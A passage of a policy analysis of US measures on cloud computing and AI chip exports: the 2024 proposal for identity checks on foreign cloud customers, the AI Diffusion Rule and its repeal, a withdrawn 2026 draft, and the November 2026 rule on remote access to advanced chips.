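The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil liberties group, considered what an individual might have to show to prove US citizenship or permanent residence. A driving licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one. That leaves a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. The proposed definition of a US person also included anyone located in the United States, but a provider cannot easily confirm a customer's location over the internet, especially if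 the customer uses a proxy.

Providers would also have to check who owns their corporate customers. If a Canadian living in Toronto owned a quarter of an Ohio software firm, the provider would have to verify the Canadian's identity, even though the firm itself would be a US person. Without this step, a foreign hacker could avoid identification by setting up an American shell company. But the step would also require American businesses to disclose their owners.

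Once a provider established that an account was wholly American, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to it. The draft did not require the provider to delete the data at that point, though Commerce asked for views on whether the final rule should. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected many companies to keep copies of passports and green cards in case an auditor asked how they had checked. It wanted the final rule to specify acceptable evidence and require companies to destroy it promptly. These changes would have removed much of the risk to Americans, although they would still have had to identify themselves to open an account.

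### Objections to the records and reports

The Center for Democracy & Technology supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American infrastructure, but its main legal objection was to the reports on AI training. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects the customer records of companies that offer storage or processing to the public, which includes most cloud providers. The government generally needs at least a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address and payment details, and may need a court order for internet address records. Under the proposed rule, providers would have routinely given the government the same information in their reports.

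The act's emergency exception applies only when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Commerce relied on the broad emergency-powers law behind the 2015 declaration, and the center argued that a general power cannot override such a specific statute. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, raised the same conflict in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) and noted that Commerce had not explained how to resolve it.

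This objection is strong, but it covers only part of the proposal. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that requiring providers to keep records, without sending them to the government, raised no problem under the act. It objected to the record keeping as disproportionate, because providers would hold two years of data on every foreign customer when only a few might be criminals. The center also saw a tension with European data protection law, which often requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer use. The stored records would also attract the kind of attackers that the rule aimed to stop.

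The Global Network Initiative was concerned about civil society organisations and marginalised people around the world. It warned that providers with large stores of personal data are likely to receive government orders to hand the data over and to be attacked by people trying to steal it. A leaked address or record of visits could be dangerous for a dissident who runs a website under a pseudonym. Companies also need confidentiality to protect their trade secrets, but they can usually give a cloud provider their names without risk.

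The two groups' concerns about individuals apply fully because the rule had no minimum scale. A dissident's website needs almost no computing, so a check that began at thousands of chips would not cover it. The objection to the AI reports applies at any scale because the Stored Communications Act protects large customers' records too. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of people affected but would not make the reports lawful.

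The Center for Democracy & Technology also thought the definition of a reportable model was so loose that it could cover almost any large model, since models that write code can help find software flaws and nearly any text generator can produce disinformation. Commerce could have narrowed the definition through its technical conditions, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the department could not lawfully set binding conditions without first inviting comment. The coalition also doubted that the emergency-powers law let the department regulate dealings between two Americans, which the questions to domestic customers arguably did.

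The coalition's most damaging objection was that the checks might not work. It quoted a September 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which found that customer checks under Executive Order 13984 would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. The committee was considering a scheme that included national identification information, which Commerce later dropped, so its finding applies slightly less directly to the 2024 rule. But a check that asks for less information is hardly more likely to catch a criminal using stolen papers. The coalition added that nobody had reliable data on which cloud services hackers used, for which attacks, or with how much harm. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, likewise agreed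 with the goal but expected the proposed solutions to be ineffective.

*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, an overview by the law firm Akin Gump, reports a concern that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. Some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure duty entirely, while others wanted the duty to cover fewer services and providers.

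### The case for asking names

In support of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to other industries that already identify their customers. Commerce added that many providers already collected the required information. Commenters had told it in 2021 that customers normally needed to give an email address and payment details to open an account, although providers did not all collect the same data. For a provider that already collects this much, the added burden is mostly verifying and storing the information.

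The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, emphasised the harms of anonymity, which fall largely on people who have no say in the arrangement between provider and customer. When an attack comes from a rented server and the provider never learned who rented it, a subpoena to the provider produces nothing useful. The government may also be unable to identify and warn other victims, a problem Commerce described in its proposal.

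This reply supports keeping accurate records at the point of sale better than it supports keeping a two-year log of every visit. Its strength also depends on how many attackers would give true details. Even a false identity can help investigators if the same card or address turns up on several accounts, but a hacker who takes over an honest customer's account passes every check. The comments do not establish how large the benefit would be, and without the data the coalition found missing, Commerce could not show that the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

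The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised Commerce to proceed with the half of the proposal that identified customers but to hold the AI monitoring until allies joined. A developer that rents thousands of chips has good reason to compare providers in different countries, and if it moves, American officials learn nothing about its model. Hackers can move too, but they then lose access to American servers, which was part of the original aim. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that honest customers who moved might end up with less secure foreign services that are easier to misuse.

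### Where the rule stands

Akin Gump expected Commerce to issue a final rule after the comments closed, but Commerce has not done so. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports and the duty to police foreign resellers. GovInfo, the government's publications site, notes that the order is no longer in force. Trump did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he had issued himself. In March 2026 he extended the cyber emergency for another year, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under it.

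| Part of the 2024 proposal | Executive order behind it | Is that order still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 13984 | Yes |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | No |
| Reports on foreign customers' AI training | 14110 | No |
| Special measures against countries or persons | 13984 | Yes |
| Exemption for providers that deter abuse | 13984, with 14110 for resellers | Only 13984 |

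Commerce could therefore still finish the identity checks, the half that CSET wanted to go first, but it has shown little sign of intending to. In 2025, AGORA still classed the rule as proposed. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) does not include it in its highlights of the bureau's spring 2025 agenda. The highlights do include a planned rule on cloud computing products, but that belongs to a separate programme on technology from foreign adversaries.

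The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three rules from the bureau, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of the department's trade-related rules, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists pending, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules but does not include the customer rule. Neither document covers everything the department does, so the rule's absence from them is weak evidence. The proposal is most likely dormant, neither finalized nor formally withdrawn.

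Although the proposal lapsed, the November 2026 export rule includes its own customer checks on rented computing, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These checks apply to data centres that use controlled chips and do not cover the student's free trial.

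## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawn replacement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was longer and stricter than the identity checks for foreign cloud customers that the US government had proposed less than a year earlier, and no government has written a more elaborate graded scheme for AI compute. The rule graded chip exports by the buyer's country, the amount of computing and the security of the company running the chips. It also limited what the largest data centres could train.

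Earlier American controls covered China and other countries of concern, because BIS thought that their armed forces and spies could use even a few advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule mainly concerned the rest of the world and clusters large enough to train a frontier model. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it worried that chips or finished models in a third country could reach China through theft or resale. It also accepted that foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers would need some data centres abroad. The rule therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted or capped most of the trade.

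### Three groups of countries

An exporter had to establish where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered. These two locations determined which of three groups the buyer belonged to.

| Group | Members | Treatment of chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Allied | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence if the buyer signs a certificate |
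| Embargoed | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | BIS presumes that it will refuse, as before |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Poland and Singapore | A licence-free allowance, then licences up to a national limit, with more for trusted operators |

BIS chose the allied countries because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members qualified. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the same group as India.

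An allied buyer promised in its certificate not to resell the chips outside the allied group and not to rent any company from outside the group enough computing to train a model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The parent-company test stopped a Chinese firm from getting the same treatment by opening an office in Frankfurt, but it also required the German subsidiary of a Polish company to get a licence.

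### Allowances, national limits and trusted operators

Buyers in the middle group could get chips in several ways. The H100 figures below are each limit divided by that chip's score of about 15,800 TPP.

| Route | Limit | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free allowance | 26.9 million TPP per owner per calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, shared by all buyers | 50,000 |
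| National Validated End User | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising in steps to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal Validated End User | A share of the company's own chips | Depends on the company |

A Validated End User is an operator that BIS has vetted in advance, so it no longer needs a licence for each shipment. Only companies from allied countries could apply for the universal version of this status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere. According to Mondaq (2025), a publisher of legal commentary, such a company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

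The limit of 50,000 applied only to buyers whom BIS had not vetted, so a country could have many more chips in total. BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips going to trusted operators would not count towards the national limit. Several national operators could work in the same country, and three could together have owned almost a million H100s there by 2027. BIS wanted the small shared limit to push serious buyers into applying for trusted status.

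The caps for national operators were about a year, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Under the formula that providers can use to estimate a customer's FLOP, a buyer at the smaller limit of 1,700 H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would need about eleven months to match the computing used to train GPT-4. A single buyer with the whole national allocation could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two months. The 1,700-chip allowance renewed every January, so a buyer who used all of it from 2025 to 2027 would have about 5,100 chips.

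### Two buyers in Poland

If a Polish university wants 500 H100s for its own research, the order comes to 7.9 million TPP, under a third of the annual allowance. The university signs a statement that it has not already received the full allowance that year and will not pass the chips to a forbidden user. The exporter must notify BIS before shipping, because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. It then sends BIS a copy of the statement within 30 days of shipping.

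Nobody asks the university what it plans to compute. The main inconvenience is that the university, which may be used to ordering computers from a local dealer, must buy directly from the exporter because the exception did not cover sales through distributors. The 500 chips do not count toward Poland's national allocation, since BIS counted only licensed chips.

Suppose a Polish cloud company wants 60,000 H100s to rent to businesses in central Europe. The chips total about 950 million TPP, more than Poland's whole allocation for three years. Even a smaller order would compete with those of every other Polish buyer, because BIS planned to approve licences until the allocation ran out and refuse them afterwards. BIS wanted a real purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year, which would have made it harder for a company to reserve a share it did not yet need.

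The Polish government could help by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. This would double the allocation to about 100,000 chips, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The company's better option is to become a National Validated End User, whose cap would have been almost exactly 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third. Poland's government might have to be involved here too. One part of the rule required an arrangement between the two governments for national status, while another provided only that the United States might seek assurances.

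A competitor across the border in Germany could have bought the same 60,000 chips without a licence or a cap. It would have signed the allied certificate, which the exporter would have sent to BIS because the order was above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s). An American cloud company with universal status could have built the site in Poland with fewer obstacles than the Polish company, if it owned around 860,000 H100s' worth of chips worldwide, so that 60,000 stayed within its 7% limit.

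### What trusted operators had to do

Most of a trusted operator's duties concerned its buildings, staff and networks. The rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required each data centre to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and to be checked every year by an accredited outside assessor. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless an alarm system could bring a response within 15 minutes.

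The operator also had to:

- prove that it did not depend on advanced chips or network equipment from companies based in D:5 countries
- bar anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of such a country from unescorted access, and look more closely at people who had worked for its companies
- count its chips twice a year, site by site, and report the totals to BIS
- keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them.

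Some of the duties protected the weights of finished models, which are the numbers that training produces. Weights form a very large file, so stealing them over a network takes either a fast connection or a lot of time. Operators had to work out how much data each connection needed for its normal job and limit it to that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months, the operator had to replace open access with a narrow interface that it had tested against theft.

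Trusted operators could not train a model of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a middle-group country, or for a customer from one, without permission. They could let such customers run finished models and make modest changes to them. An operator could usually apply this test from its billing records, since only its few largest customers could be doing a training run of that size.

A national operator had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when it applied, unless the law forbade this, and a list of current customers every six months. The rule set no minimum customer size, so a Polish national operator would have had to list a Warsaw hospital renting ten chips. Universal operators did not have to send such lists, so the hospital could have kept its name out of BIS's files by renting from an American universal operator. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, since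 the hospital is no more dangerous as a Polish company's customer.

### The control on unreleased models

BIS also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Its default was to refuse licences for recipients from outside the allied group. Companies from allied countries could store such weights anywhere except the embargoed countries, as long as the site met the security standards. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

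The controls on model weights were strict because anyone who stole the weights once could send copies anywhere. BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

The threshold would also have risen automatically as developers published better models. BIS exempted published models and any closed model weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download. It gave the job of comparing models to the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

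BIS put no new limits on using a model over the internet. A Polish company could send questions to a frontier model in Virginia but could not obtain the model's weights.

American cloud companies were also supposed to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from outside the allied group trained a model above the threshold. The company was to ask whether the customer intended to take the weights abroad and, if so, make sure that somebody applied for a licence. Egan and Heim had proposed this kind of customer check. The threshold was high enough that very few customers would ever meet it.

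### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration dropped it 48 hours earlier, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks. The Commerce Department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a simpler replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation.

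The announcement left the rule legally in effect, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, confirmed in a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had argued that the announcement only described how its staff would use their discretion. The GAO disagreed and found that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

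Exporters therefore spent a year and a half under a regulation that they could break without expecting a penalty. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the promise not to enforce it did not cover sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, because the licence requirement for those sales predated the Diffusion Rule.

BIS formally rescinded the rule in the November 2026 regulation on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

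The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the regulation's statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows from experience whether the allocations would have held or how many operators would have applied for trusted status.

### The draft of March 2026

The promised replacement nearly arrived in early 2026. On 5 March the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a draft that graded exports mainly by the number of chips:

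- For fewer than 1,000 chips, the buyer could avoid a licence if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented anyone from linking them into a cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give the United States assurances.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export officials might also visit the site.
- Above that, the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

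The draft would also have applied to close allies. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, and that officials might still change or shelve the plan. The draft did not cover model weights. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and wanted to build on its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

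BIS had sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule's entry on the government's regulatory agenda described a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, so the rule was very probably the plan Reuters had seen, or a version of it.

The two buyers would have fared quite differently under the draft, and so would their German counterparts.

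| Buyer | Diffusion Rule | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Polish university, 500 chips | Signed statement and notice to BIS | Monitoring by the seller and software against clustering, or a licence |
| German university, 500 chips | Signed certificate | The same as in Poland |
| Polish cloud company, 60,000 chips | Vetting as a trusted operator | Assurances from the Polish government |
| German cloud company, 60,000 chips | Signed certificate, with a copy to BIS | Assurances from the German government |

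The draft's lightest tier would have been awkward for a university, because researchers who want 500 chips often want to train one model across many of them, which the software would have prevented. A department whose students each need a chip or two could have accepted that condition, but a group training its own language model would have had to apply for a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, the university could have linked all 500 chips.

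Ongoing monitoring by the seller would also have been more intrusive than a signed form, especially if the seller recorded how busy each chip was as well as its location.

### Country or order size

Grading by country takes little information. The exporter needs to know where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is usually in company records, and an honest buyer can tell in advance what treatment to expect. But grading by country treats every buyer in a country the same, from a careless reseller to a well-guarded national laboratory. BIS tried to correct for this with trusted status, which added much of the rule's complexity.

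Order size is a better guide to whether a buyer could train a frontier model, but a chip seller, like a cloud provider, sees only its own customers' orders. To address this in the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance, BIS counted all purchases by the same ultimate parent together and collected buyers' statements so that it could compare them. A company that concealed its ownership of several shell companies could still have claimed several allowances. Under the draft, a buyer might have built several smaller sites to stay in a lower tier, unless BIS added them together.

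A limit based on chip count also becomes outdated as chips get faster. Using TPP avoids this, because each faster chip uses up more of the limit. If the draft had counted chips alone, it would have treated 1,000 of the newest chips the same as 1,000 H100s, which do far less work.

Under the draft, a buyer's country would still have affected whether it could get chips. A company that wanted 60,000 chips would have needed its government to make a deal with the United States, and companies whose governments had poor relations with Washington might have had no way to buy. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration who was then at the Institute for Progress, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help against diversion and make the largest sites more secure. But he thought its licence requirements were "overly broad" and feared that the administration would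 use them as leverage over allies. His concern is understandable, because investment in American data centres does not prevent chip theft abroad.

The allies outside the list of 18 had the most reason to object to the Diffusion Rule. Every country in the middle group also had the same national allocation of 50,000 chips, whether it was India, with 1.4 billion people, or Iceland, with fewer than half a million. BIS could justify the caps for national operators by pointing to the clusters that frontier training would need. It gave no comparable reason for the uniform national allocation, except that larger buyers could apply for trusted status.

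Buyers who reach a cap may also turn to other suppliers. The Diffusion Rule limited this by covering chips made abroad with American technology, which left mainly Chinese chipmakers as alternatives. Trusted operators could not depend on Chinese chips, so a cloud company in the middle group might have had to choose between the two supply chains. This objection to caps becomes stronger as Chinese chips improve and become more available. BIS had accepted similar reasoning for AI models, which it did not control when equally good ones were available from foreign sources.

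The risk of diversion is the better argument for covering the whole world, since a smuggler can use a buyer in any country, and BIS maintained that some risk remained even with a vetted company in an allied country. But the rule's allowances left room for smuggling. A shell company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and chips that an operator reported as lost or resold stopped counting towards its cap. BIS would have seen those reports only after the chips were gone. The draft's software to prevent clustering would have dealt with small diverted batches more directly, if smugglers could not remove it.

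The case for the security duties is stronger. A site with tens of thousands of chips is an attractive target for thieves, may hold a model worth stealing, and has an owner who can afford guards and auditors. The duties would have made such a site safer in any country, and they did not apply to small buyers. It is harder to see why a site that met them should also have been capped.

Evidence from Southeast Asia partly supports BIS's concern about third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as controls on China tightened. The national allocation would have limited ordinary purchases in all four. But much of the demand came from Chinese companies that rented the chips there and so did not need to smuggle them. The Diffusion Rule restricted rentals only for training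 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, so Chinese companies could have kept renting chips for anything smaller.

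## The November 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips remotely

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, mainly targets the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a foreign data centre that rents computing to companies from Macau or a D:5 country, once that computing exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. Computing for systems that only recommend products or content does not count towards this threshold. The rule therefore grades oversight by the customer's identity and by the scale and use of the computing, and a data centre's operator needs information on all three to know whether the licence requirement applies.

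US documents now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The term comes from Executive Order 14434, and a footnote in the rule explains the substitution. An "advanced SI chip" is an ordinary AI chip such as the H100.

### How renting stayed open

The controls of October 2023 required a licence to export chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not state whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company buys and rents to a Chinese one (National Law Review, 2026). Companies had reason to think it did not, because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. BIS reasoned that the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls that advice "widely cited".

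BIS issued new guidance in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, the guidance restricted certain AI training even on rented machines, and BIS warned exporters against "self-blinding", or deliberately not learning awkward facts. BIS also told exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts. Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips for ordinary commercial work.

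In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chips easier for Chinese companies to buy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. The conditions included third-party testing, a volume cap of 50% of what the seller ships to American customers, and customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The checks matter because a data centre in China can rent out its H200s to someone who could not get a licence to buy them.

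Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act that month, by an overwhelming majority. The bill, which BIS lobbied for, would let the agency control access to chips through cloud services. It has not become law, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 controls still covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Singapore office, for example, could not buy H100s without a licence. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance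 also left open whether the Singapore office could rent chips from someone else.

### What triggers the licence

| Ground | Test | What the operator must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Who owns and controls each customer |
| Scale | Such customers get more than 12 million aggregate TPP at one data centre or across linked ones | How many chips of each type they can use |
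| Use | No licence if the computing serves only a commercial recommender system | What the job does |

The customer's own location makes no difference. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, including Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, whose companies are unlikely to rent hundreds of advanced chips.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. It still presumes that it will refuse direct sales of the newest chips to Chinese companies, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting B200s in Norway than of buying them. Egan and Heim argue that a provider can switch off rented chips, which would justify the difference if someone monitors the tenant after BIS grants the licence.

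A separate part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high there. This again grades oversight by country, though on a much smaller scale than the repealed country tiers did. Recipients with American headquarters or parents do not need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports that identify the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The exemption does not cover the rental control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must count its Chinese customers' chips like any other operator.

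### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review did.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

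TPP also converts into training operations. Dividing it by 16 gives trillions of 16-bit operations per second, so 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. With the chips running at 40% of that peak, a year of 31.5 million seconds yields:

7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and about half of what training GPT-4 took. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers would get twice as many operations from the same chips, but at lower precision.

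WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed ordinary buyers. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023, renting the 758 H100s for a year would cost about $33 million. The chips would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to check more carefully.

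No company would train a leading model on 758 H100s, since the model would be out of date before it was finished. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on other military and intelligence uses. BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, and a customer can run a finished model on far fewer chips than its developer needed. A customer could also use 758 chips to adapt an existing model or train a specialised one. Training AlphaFold 2, which took under 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would take less than four days. BIS can set the threshold this low because it applies only to customers from Macau and the D:5 countries. If it applied to every customer in the world, it would cover thousands of ordinary companies.

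The threshold measures how much computing a customer can use at one time, not how much it uses in total. A Chinese company that rents 3,000 H100s for one day has 47 million TPP, well over the limit, and gets about 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 40% utilisation. Another company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit but gets about 85 times as many operations. One advantage of measuring capacity is that an operator can read it from the contract before the work starts, whereas it would know total use only afterwards.

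### Counting across customers

An operator has to work out how much of its capacity goes to companies that BIS would count. Suppose a Japanese operator has two linked sites and these customers among its largest:

| Customer | Chips it can use | Aggregate TPP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka games studio with a parent in Shenzhen | 400 H100s | 6.3 million | Yes |
| Trading firm in Hong Kong | 100 B200s | 3.6 million | Yes |
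| Singapore start-up training a model for a Beijing carmaker | 200 H100s | 3.2 million | Yes, because of the carmaker |
| Online shop with a parent in Hangzhou, recommending products | 300 H100s | 4.7 million | No, if the exclusion applies |
| Japanese university | 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | No |

The access that counts totals 13.1 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but no single customer has more than 6.3 million. BIS has not made clear whether it adds separate customers together, which determines whether the operator's next shipment of chips needs a licence. Its summary of the rule refers to computing for "companies", while the explanation that follows refers to "an entity". WilmerHale describes the count as the access that all the companies in scope receive. Katten advises operators to track computing for each customer group, meaning a parent and its subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster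 considers the threshold and the aggregation method key points for companies to raise in their comments.

Counting all customers together would prevent a group of Chinese companies from splitting a large cluster among themselves. However, the games studio's lawful rental could then become a problem when the unrelated trading firm signed a contract. Counting by customer group is fairer to tenants and easier to apply, but a customer that concealed its ownership could divide one order among several companies.

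The total in the example passes the threshold only because it includes the start-up. Without the start-up, the count would be 9.9 million, which is below the threshold on either reading, so the result depends on what a Singapore company discloses about its client in Beijing.

BIS also counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The link can be purely digital, so a large cloud company that moves jobs freely between its regions may have to treat all of them as one site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the machines that serve customers from Macau and the D:5 countries separate from those that serve everyone else.

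WilmerHale points out that "remote access" is also undefined. This hardly matters for a customer who reserves 400 chips by contract, but it matters a good deal for a shared pool, where a hundred customers may each be able to use up to 2,000 chips but rarely use more than ten. BIS could count the most a customer might use, the number it reserves, or its average use.

### The customer's customer

BIS also expects a chip exporter to collect information about the data centre's checks on its customers and to be able to hand it over. The checks have to cover whether any customer is "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons from Macau or a D:5 country. So a company that sells servers to the Japanese operator would need to know something about the games studio.

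If the operator refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. This goes further than the usual test, which is whether the seller is aware of a high probability of such use, because the lack of an answer itself counts as evidence. Without the presumption, a seller could be protected if it never asked or if the operator did not answer.

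Part of the burden falls on operators with legitimate reasons to withhold information. Many contracts forbid an operator to name its customers, and a server maker that receives the names may also supply the operator's competitors. European operators have to consider data protection law when the information concerns individual owners. BIS asks for "sufficient information" about the checks, which leaves room for an operator to describe its procedure and certify the result without handing over a customer list, though a cautious seller may want more.

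Operators also have to consider their customers' dealings with D:5 companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the licence covers access for a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. The first two cases resemble subcontracting, and an operator can ask about them in the contract. Providing models is a much broader category. If the Singapore start-up also used 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for 500 business clients, including one Chinese airline, BIS could count all 1,000 chips or only the airline's share, perhaps two or three. Counting all the chips would make one minor client enough to require a licence, while counting only the airline's share would require the start-up to measure each client's use and report it to the operator.

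Katten recommends that operators get written statements from customers about how they will use the chips, ban resale to companies from the restricted countries, and reserve the right to audit or cut off a customer. It advises lenders that finance data centres to check as well. The written statements are only as reliable as the customers who sign them, but a false one gives the operator grounds to end the contract and gives BIS grounds to act.

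### Chips already in place

BIS also covers chips that have already been exported. If a data centre starts supplying more than the threshold to customers from Macau or a D:5 country, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within the country, which needs a licence. This applies even if the current owner was not involved in the original export. In the Japanese example, an operator already supplying 11 million TPP to such customers could need a licence to sign up one more, even if it had bought no new chips.

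The exporter must warn the recipient of this in writing when it ships without a licence. The rule still covers chips installed in a foreign-made server. American export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but BIS has removed that exemption for cases where someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

Operators that were already supplying "significant" computing to these customers before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, or define "significant" here. The word seems to mean the 12 million threshold, but an operator just below that figure cannot be certain that it is safe.

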